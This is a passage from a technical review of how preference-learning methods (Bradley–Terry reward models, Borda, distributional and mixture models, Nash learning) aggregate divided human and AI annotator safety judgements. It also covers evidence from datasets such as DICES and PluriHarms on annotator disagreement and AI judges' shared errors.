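We can see the problem with $\beta=5$. Suppose 20% of annotators value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group prefers A to any other option 99.3% of the time, and the second does so 37.8% of the time. Together they prefer A about half the time:

$$0.2\times0.993+0.8\times0.378\approx0.50.$$

Every other pair also splits evenly. The average value of A is 0.20 and that of every other option is 0.08, but the comparisons give a ranking method no reason to choose A. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

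$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. For $\beta=5$ this is about 2.5. The Borda winner, and so the Bradley–Terry winner, is guaranteed to be within the square of this factor, or about 6.4. The true worst case for Borda lies somewhere between the two numbers.

The guarantee for Bradley–Terry weakens when training must keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three replies, A, B and C. Nearly all comparisons involve C, which is popular, but the original chatbot almost never produces it, so training can do little except choose between A and B. Most people slightly prefer A to B, but a tiny minority strongly prefers B. Since A and B usually lose to C, the majority's mild preference hardly shows in the data, and the minority's support gives B the higher score. The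 loss of average value in such cases can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not measure how often real data resemble them. The loss is also exponential only when the compared replies differ greatly from those the original chatbot produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the comparisons use the chatbot's typical replies.

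### Near-duplicates and unanimous preferences

Adding the full answer made the refusal lose, but adding a slightly worse copy of the cautious answer would have had the same effect. Suppose the developer samples a refusal and two cautious answers, one of which has a small flaw that every annotator notices. The 55 rank the refusal first, the good cautious answer second and the flawed one last. The 45 rank the good cautious answer first, the flawed one second and the refusal last. These rankings follow the same pattern as those in the table, so the good cautious answer wins with a Borda score of 0.725, whereas the refusal would have won without the flawed copy.

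Language models often generate many versions of the same reply, so the number of versions in a data set may depend more on sampling than on anyone's preferences. Copies can also lower the Borda score of the reply they resemble. In the original example, if the developer had sampled nine equally good cautious answers and annotators had split evenly between them, each would have a Borda score of 0.545, and the refusal would win because its score would still be 0.55.

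*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates and proposes a weighted version that is not. It gives a reply less weight when similar replies surround it, so the nine cautious answers would together count for about as much as one. The guarantee holds only if small changes to a reply have small effects on the probability that people prefer it, so it covers the nine equally good answers but not the flawed copy, which loses to its near-twin every time. The developer must also decide how to measure similarity, and some measures might treat two replies that differ only by the word "not" as copies.

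Unanimity is a more basic requirement. If every annotator prefers one reply to another, the model should give the preferred reply a higher score. Borda always satisfies this, so a Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each reply does too. But a reward model calculates scores from shared features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can violate unanimity, even with complete rankings from every annotator.

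Their proof uses three replies, A, B and C, and a near-copy of each. Suppose A, B and C have two features with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each copy has 0.01 less of the first feature, and the copy of C, called C′, also has 0.005 more of the second.

- 60% of annotators give the features weights of 1 and 4. They rank A, B, C, and prefer C′ to C because they value its extra amount of the second feature.
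- 40% give them weights of −1 and 0. They rank C, B, A, and prefer C′ to C because it has less of the first feature.

Everyone therefore prefers C′ to C. But the fit depends mostly on the large differences between A, B and C. Their best-fitting scores are almost evenly spaced, so the model gives a weight of about 0.27 to the first feature and almost none to the second. Since C′ has less of the first feature than C, the model ranks it lower.

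The mistake in this example is tiny because C and C′ are nearly identical and have nearly identical scores. The proof shows that reward models can override unanimous preferences, not that they often do, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They also prove that any rule for such models that uses only the direction of each majority can violate unanimity, so fitting the model to majority votes instead does not solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends the failure to more flexible reward models.

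Ge and colleagues also offer a rule that avoids it. The rule considers only replies that some set of feature weights could put first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one that beats the most others by majority. It fills the remaining places the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a different algorithm that violates unanimity less often than the standard fit on both simulated and real data, and works with missing comparisons and majority cycles. Both methods are limited to weighted sums of features.

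### Learning a range of scores

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, an early attempt to deal with hidden context. A standard reward model gives each reply one score, but theirs gives it a distribution of possible scores. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the reply or that its score depends on the criteria they used.

In the first version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$ for each reply. The probability of preferring reply $a$ to reply $b$ is

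$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\tau_a^2+\tau_b^2}}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's model, except that the amount of variation can differ between replies. The second version, called categorical, outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a reply that some people love and others hate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include the criterion, so the criterion was hidden context. They then took 187 adversarial prompts, each with one safe and one harmful reply, and recorded how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher. They also measured how often the models' scores matched human judgements of helpfulness on other prompts.

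| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

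The cautious versions compare replies by the 1st percentile of their distributions instead of the mean, so a reply scores well only if even the low end of its distribution is good. With the categorical model, this reduced harmful preferences to 25 of 187, compared with 47 for the standard model, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points.

Without the cautious rule, both distributional models did worse than the standard one, so the improvement came from the rule. The rule still needed the distributions, because a single score has no low end to compare. The distributions also helped detect the problem. The mean-and-variance model attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the mixed data, compared with 11% when trained on helpfulness alone and 23% on harmlessness alone.

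However, the researchers had deliberately strengthened the hidden context. In the original data, the prompt usually indicated the criterion, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. So they had another AI model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. The benefit could be smaller on ordinary data, where the prompt often makes the criterion clear. The experiment also tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them.

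Later theory gives more reasons for caution. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the Borda theorem to explain the standard model's failures, but the theorem assumes a separate score for each reply. Ge and colleagues showed that shared features can break even Borda's most basic guarantee. The work by Gölz and colleagues implies that no method, including distributional preference learning, can reliably recover average values from single comparisons. The width of the distributions that distributional preference learning produces also depends partly on their assumed shape, and on the assumption that the scores of two replies vary independently even when the same person judges both.

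### Separating the groups

A more direct approach is to fit a mixture of several Bradley–Terry or Mallows models, each with its own scores or central ranking, and estimate how many annotators belong to each. In the opening example, a mixture of two groups with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 reproduces all three observed shares exactly, which a single Bradley–Terry model cannot do. If annotators make no mistakes, this is the only mixture of rankings that fits. The unanimous preference for the cautious answer over the full one leaves three possible rankings, and the other two shares determine how common each one is.

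Most data are less informative. As in the earlier Mallows example, a population divided evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A produces the same pairwise shares as one with completely random rankings. Gölz and colleagues note that earlier research showed such mixtures can be impossible to identify. With one comparison per person, a program cannot tell which answers come from people who share a ranking.

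Asking each person a second question can distinguish these two populations. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the random one only a third do. Asking people to choose the best of the three options would also work, because nobody in the divided population would choose B, but a third of the random population would.

Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, in models where preferences depend on a reply's features, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences under fairly mild conditions. Best-of-three questions identify the mix almost completely under a separate set of conditions. The two-comparison results show that Raheja and Pochhi (2026) make too strong a claim in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* when they say that rankings of three or more replies are necessary. However, the data must record which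 answers came from the same person.

Each answer then helps to identify an annotator's group. Suppose members of the first group prefer the refusal to the full answer 90% of the time and members of the second do so 10% of the time. If 55% of annotators belong to the first group, someone who prefers the refusal belongs to it with probability

$$\frac{0.55\times0.9}{0.55\times0.9+0.45\times0.1}\approx0.92.$$

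A program can alternate between estimating these probabilities and refitting each group's scores, much as the Dawid–Skene method does for labels. Halpern and colleagues describe a more recent approach that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed shares, without sorting annotators into groups.

After identifying the groups, a developer still has to decide what the chatbot should do. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but the first scores higher when people's values are multiplied together, a standard way of favouring equality. A developer could also offer several replies or let users choose between reward models. For a dangerous request, though, letting users choose could give dangerous instructions to those who want them.

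### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, instead of giving each reply a score. It then looks for a chatbot whose replies win at least half their comparisons, on average, against those of any other chatbot. This chatbot is the equilibrium of a game between two chatbots, which developers approach by training the chatbot against versions of itself.

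For a fixed set of replies, the solution is called a maximal lottery. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Any ranking must contradict one of these majorities. The maximal lottery instead chooses A with probability 0.25, B with probability 0.25 and C with probability 0.5. Against A, for example, it wins

$$0.25\times0.5+0.25\times0.3+0.5\times0.6=0.5$$

of the time, and the result is the same against B and C. The chatbot's behaviour therefore reflects the cycle. For a safety question this may be undesirable, because if C were dangerous instructions, the chatbot would provide them half the time.

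Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average value among methods that use one comparison per person, with a distortion of at most about 2.5 when $\beta=5$. The guarantee still holds when training keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, and doesn't depend on which pairs people compared most often. Exact copies of a reply don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

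When there is no cycle at the top, Nash learning follows the majority. In the opening example, the refusal beats both alternatives by 55 to 45, so Nash learning with no limit on how far the chatbot may change would produce a refusal every time. The 45 annotators who ranked the refusal last would always get their last choice, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would give everyone their first or second choice.

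## Whether safety labels fit the models' assumptions

Nash learning and the other methods for divided annotators still treat each answer as evidence of what someone prefers. The basic Bradley–Terry model also assumes that annotators share a standard, that a stable preference lies behind each answer, and that errors are independent. It requires that whether an answer is missing does not depend on what it would have been, and that a single scale of better and worse is enough. Researchers have plenty of evidence about how people and AI models judge safety, but most of it is categories and ratings, which test some of these assumptions only indirectly.

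### What ratings can show about comparisons

A strict annotator might rate two replies 2 and 1 out of 5, while a lenient one rates them 5 and 4. They disagree on both ratings but would choose the same reply in a comparison. With categories, two annotators can label both replies safe but disagree about which is safer.

A simple formula separates leniency from preference. Let annotator $k$'s rating of reply $i$ be

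$$R_{ki}=a_k+v_i+\text{error},$$

where $a_k$ is the annotator's general leniency and $v_i$ is the quality of the reply. Subtracting one of the annotator's ratings from another removes $a_k$, so leniency has no effect on which reply the annotator prefers. Ratings count against a ranking model only if annotators put the replies in different orders.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) gives an example with an AI judge. The order of its ratings matched the human consensus about as closely as an individual person's did, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. But it gave lower scores than people did in two test settings, averaging 2.5 in one of them, compared with the human annotators' 3.3. Such a judge could supply good comparisons but misleading safety ratings.

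### Do annotators share a standard?

Direct evidence from comparisons is limited. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of a mixed set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) judged the two qualities separately and agreed with each other on 66.5% of safety comparisons and 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons.

A Bradley–Terry model can produce an agreement rate of 66.5%. If 79% of annotators preferred the same reply in every pair, two chosen at random would agree 0.79² + 0.21² = 67% of the time. They would agree about as often if annotators were unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. To find a conflict with the model, researchers need either many answers on each pair, to check whether score gaps are additive, or several answers from each person, to check whether the same people are always in the minority.

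Ratings provide more detail. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They aimed for a balance of age and ethnic groups, asked 16 safety questions about each conversation, and removed 19 people for careless work. Just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

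*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for these ratings. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the calculation counted all mismatches equally, two annotators labeling the same conversation disagreed roughly 40% of the time.

In DICES, white annotators agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did on two measures, and the same was true of Latine annotators on a third. Xu and colleagues found that demographic traits only weakly predicted individual ratings, which they attribute to the complexity of judging harm.

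In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) tested whether culture helps predict people's ratings after allowing for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. They assigned raters to cultural zones by country, using zones based on the World Values Survey, and analysed eight data sets. Culture improved the predictions in six, including PRISM, in which people from many countries rated their own conversations with chatbots. The improvement in PRISM was statistically significant (p = 0.012) but explained only about 1% of the variation between raters. In DIVE, where 636 people judged AI-generated images, adding culture to the demographic traits did not detectably improve the predictions (p = 0.581).

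These tests measure how lenient people are more than how they order the items. The statistical model adds a constant to the ratings of everyone in a zone, and this constant has the same role as $a_k$ in the formula above. A significant result therefore shows that people in some zones are stricter, but they could still rank the items in the same order as everyone else.

Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that a majority would probably consider unsafe in exactly one of four broad cultural groupings. About 10% of items qualified in most data sets, and 14% did in DIVE. They could not run this test on PRISM, where only one person rated each conversation. Some items probably qualified by chance. Suppose half the people in each of two groupings considered an item unsafe. With three votes from each grouping, the minimum the researchers allowed, the test would flag that item about 22% of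 the time. With a stricter cutoff, about 3% of items qualified overall. A grouping that simply judged more strictly would also be the only one to reject some borderline items, even if it ranked items in the same order as the others.

Trained professionals may not judge responses by the same standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the rating guide and practising. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts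 or self-harm than on responses about ADHD.

Much of this disagreement was about how high the scores should be overall. One of the eight qualities was how clearly a response set out the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this quality because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought suggesting professional help was enough and gave higher marks.

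Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring high when others scored low. But if one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rater had ranked any response above another. The strict psychiatrist's ratings are tied in about 85% of possible pairs, so they give little evidence of how that psychiatrist would rank the responses.

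The psychiatrists interviewed seemed to judge safety differently, in ways that would affect comparisons. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another said that a safe response could be so cold that the person would close the chat and never try again. Given a cold, careful reply and a warmer, riskier one, these two might disagree every time, and a Bradley–Terry model would treat their disagreement as noise. Three interviews are too few to show how common such disagreement is, and none of the psychiatrists compared responses directly.

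### Answers made up on the spot

Annotators may also choose a reply without preferring it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

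Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but answers anyway to complete the task. People form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change with the wording of the question. Measurement artifacts come from problems such as misreading. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings.

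Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings on a 100-point scale from the PRISM dataset. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. Of these, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they classified only inconsistent ratings, these counts don't measure how common either is among all ratings. About 20% of all pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges in the data had inconsistent ratings.

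They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, and 71% differed by 15 or less.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because inconsistent people tended to give lower harm ratings. The rating scale could explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

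This problem may affect comparisons less. A person who uses a 100-point scale erratically could still prefer the same reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete replies is sometimes more direct, and that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They are more worried about judgements that depend on contested values.

A direct test is to show people the same pair again after they have had time to forget their answers. Suppose people choose X over Y in 70% of answers. The table gives three explanations for this split and how often a person's two answers would match under each.

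| Explanation | Same person, asked twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 70% chance of choosing X each time | 58% | 58% |
| 40% always choose X and 60% answer at random | 70% | 58% |
| 70% always choose X and 30% always choose Y | 100% | 58% |

The first explanation is the one the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In the second, some answers are made up, and in the third, the population is divided. Collecting only one answer per person cannot distinguish these explanations, however many people answer.

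A made-up answer can also be repeatable if the same irrelevant cue prompts it each time. A good test would therefore reword the question and swap the replies' positions on the screen. It could also let people say they have no preference, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that survey results shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. These checks would still miss an annotator who consistently misunderstands the question, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive". Detecting this requires interviews or more detailed statistical tests.

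Ghafouri and colleagues argue that adding parameters for each annotator to a Bradley–Terry model isn't enough to handle such noise, because different kinds of answer need different treatment. Random answers should get no weight, but if an answer changes with the wording, the question should be improved. Using a single reliability parameter for each annotator also assumes that the same people lack a view on every pair, but someone could have firm opinions about weapons and none about political neutrality. Developers probably can't screen out inconsistent people in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms.

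### Mistakes that lean one way

If annotators make the same mistake, adding more of them does not average it out. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found such a mistake in DICES by fitting simple rules to each annotator's labels and comparing them with rules fitted to expert labels. The task was to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some annotators marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the reply was safe. This mistake pushes labels towards "unsafe", but it should matter less when annotators compare two replies, because both follow the same user message.

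The way DICES combines answers can add errors in the same direction, because a "yes" to any of the 16 questions makes the overall rating unsafe. If an annotator answered "yes" by mistake to 2% of questions, they would label about 28% of safe conversations unsafe.

### Items that annotators skip or developers discard

Discarding comparisons on which annotators disagree exaggerates score gaps and could also remove the safety cases that matter most. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD, so keeping only the responses they agreed on would tend to remove more of the responses about suicide. Forced choices between two replies cause a similar problem. Without an "unsure" option, an undecided annotator must either skip the pair or make up an answer.

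Checking only some labels can also mislead. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that human annotators changed the safe-or-unsafe label on 27.5% of the prompts they rechecked from WildGuardMix, a public data set for training safety classifiers. The researchers had selected borderline prompts whose existing labels differed from a strong classifier's, so the rate for the whole data set is probably lower. Correcting only these prompts would also miss any errors that the classifier shared with the original annotators.

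### One scale, and where it becomes unsafe

A single score may not be enough to represent safety. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into 19 categories with three levels of severity, and annotators could reasonably disagree about whether a minor risk of violence is worse than a serious breach of privacy. Overall preferences also depend on helpfulness. When the crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* gave one overall preference instead of judging helpfulness and safety separately, their agreement fell to 61.7%. This fits with people weighing the two qualities differently, though an overall judgement may simply be harder to make.

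Some qualities do fit on one scale. The psychiatrists rated the severity and likelihood of a potential harm separately, but the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91, so a single score would have captured most of both.

Even a perfect ranking by harmfulness would not show where danger begins, because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. Ji and colleagues therefore also asked whether each response was harmful. Their "cost model" gives a response a score $C$, which is higher for more harmful responses, and training uses a label $s$ that is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The labels add these terms to the loss:

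$$-\log\sigma(s_wC_w)-\log\sigma(s_lC_l).$$

Here $w$ is the response that annotators judged more harmful, $l$ is the other, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a single score. A harmful response adds 0.13 to the loss if its score is 2, but 2.13 if it is −2. Raising every score by the same amount now changes the loss, so zero becomes the boundary between harmless and harmful. When Ji and colleagues asked people to grade responses for safety, a score of zero fell between the highest unsafe grade and the lowest safe one.

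The boundary still depends on whose labels the developer uses. In DICES, safety experts and the majority of annotators disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The experts alone labelled 30% unsafe, while the majority alone labelled 4% unsafe. This imbalance suggests that the experts had a stricter threshold, and both groups may have ranked the conversations in much the same order. If so, comparisons would have shown little disagreement, but a filter trained on the experts' labels would block many conversations that the majority accepted.

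### AI annotators

AI models' safety labels also conflict. Oesterling and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and smaller systems, label responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. The responses came from BeaverTails, a public data set of prompts and responses with safety labels. Pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the responses. All five models are now well behind the best available.

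Newer models with detailed instructions have done better. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of the technology company Cisco wrote a rulebook for each category of harm. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. Human annotators and three leading AI models used the rulebooks to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. The table shows, per 1,000 conversations, how often the three annotators did not all agree on whether the user had harmful intent.

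| Category | Three humans | Three AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

These figures cannot be compared directly with those for BeaverTails, which measure how often two annotators conflicted. With two possible labels, three annotators who disagree must split 2 to 1, so two of the three pairs conflict. For non-violent crime, an average pair of humans therefore conflicted on about 20% of conversations and an average pair of AI models on about 6%.

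Models can agree often and still be wrong. If three models each made independent mistakes on 2.9% of conversations, they would fail to agree on about 84 per 1,000. If they also misread one rule in the same way and gave another 10% of conversations the same wrong label, the number without full agreement would fall to about 76 per 1,000, because the models would be unanimous on that 10%.

Several studies have found shared errors of this kind. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provide only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations among more accurate models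 and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary language models and a different type of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels.

In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges and three people rated the safety of 80 examples from 1 to 5. The AI judges' ratings of final responses exactly matched a human annotator's 87% of the time, and the AI judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. This is some evidence for using AI judges on typical cases, but 80 examples are too few to rule out shared mistakes on rare ones.

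Berlin and Swanda also looked at the 91 cases where the human majority and the AI majority disagreed about intent, and found that people often assigned a conversation to only one category when several applied, or reacted to alarming language without following the rules. However, they judged these cases by their own rulebook, so the check shows whether the people or the AIs followed it more closely, not whether the rulebook was right.

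AI models are also poor substitutes for diverse human annotators. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could predict the safety judgements of different cultural groups. On the only data set they tested that included all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labelled everything unsafe. Models trained on human labels were somewhat better at finding items on which the groups would disagree, so they could help developers decide which items need human annotators from several cultures.

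Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges' comparisons sometimes form loops. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks for loops by having a judge compare three chatbots' answers to the same instruction. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that other researchers tried six prompts to reduce loops, with limited success. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o produced fewer loops than a much smaller model. The judges in these tests compared general quality, so loop rates could differ for safety comparisons.

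Some loops may come from the order in which the judge reads the answers, since GPT-4o tended to favour whichever came first. If three answers are equally good and the judge reads A before B, B before C, and C before A, this bias alone produces a loop. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal the bias.

A judge can produce no loops and still be a bad judge. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a loop, regardless of content. Asking judges to reason step by step before choosing made them more accurate but also produced more loops.

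*Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several AI judges and estimates how reliable each judge's comparisons are. As with human annotators, these estimates can favour a mistake that most judges share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared errors.

### Changing how annotators work

Long rulebooks can make AI labels much more consistent. Berlin and Swanda tested theirs on WildChat, a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. With one-paragraph definitions, models disagreed with a reference model on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. The full rulebooks reduced this to under 3 for the leading models. It is less clear whether they help human annotators, because all the annotators in the HarmBench test used the full rulebooks and there was no comparison with shorter ones. Berlin and Swanda believe the rulebooks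 are too long for people to keep in mind.

A policy makes labels consistent partly by deciding disputed questions in advance. One sentence on whether a response must say that it comes from an AI could have made most of the psychiatrists' labels for that quality agree without changing their opinions. A Bradley–Terry model trained on such labels would estimate how well a response follows the policy, and its scores would no longer reflect how many experts objected to the rule.

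It therefore helps to know why annotators disagree before writing a rule. Oesterling and colleagues recommend clearer instructions if annotators misunderstood the task, and a more precise policy if the wording was ambiguous. The DICES instructions, for example, did not specify whether a chatbot that changes the subject has responded safely. If people's values differ, the developer has to decide whose views count. Berlin and Swanda look for ambiguous rules by finding conversations that models from different companies label differently, but this method misses rules that every model misapplies in the same way.

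Comparison data offer some support for giving each objective its own label, because agreement in *Safe RLHF* was higher for separate judgements than for overall ones. Ji and colleagues trained chatbots on both kinds of data. One beat its original version on harmlessness 94.0% of the time when trained on separate judgements, compared with 88.6% when trained on overall preferences. The training method also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Berlin and Swanda separate the user's intent from harmful content in the conversation. For example, a conversation in which a chatbot refuses to write a defamatory message can contain harmful intent without harmful content.

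Expert review can correct factual mistakes and misread instructions. In DICES, one expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. These experts also wrote the guidelines for annotators, so they were well placed to apply a policy consistently. The psychiatrists worked independently and did not arrive at a shared standard. A developer who wants to learn about such differences should have each expert independently record an answer and a reason before the group settles on a label.

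Most of these checks require a record of who gave each answer. Without it, researchers cannot compare a person's repeated answers, estimate reliability or identify groups with different preferences. Oesterling and colleagues could find the misread instructions in DICES three years after its release because the data set links every rating to an annotator. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate papers and found only eight data sets that recorded both demographic and geographic information.

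Detailed personal information also makes annotators easier to identify. An anonymous code for each person is enough to measure reliability and consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even a small subset of items would be informative. Studying cultural differences requires some information about people's backgrounds, but developers could collect it from a smaller group of annotators who agree to provide it.
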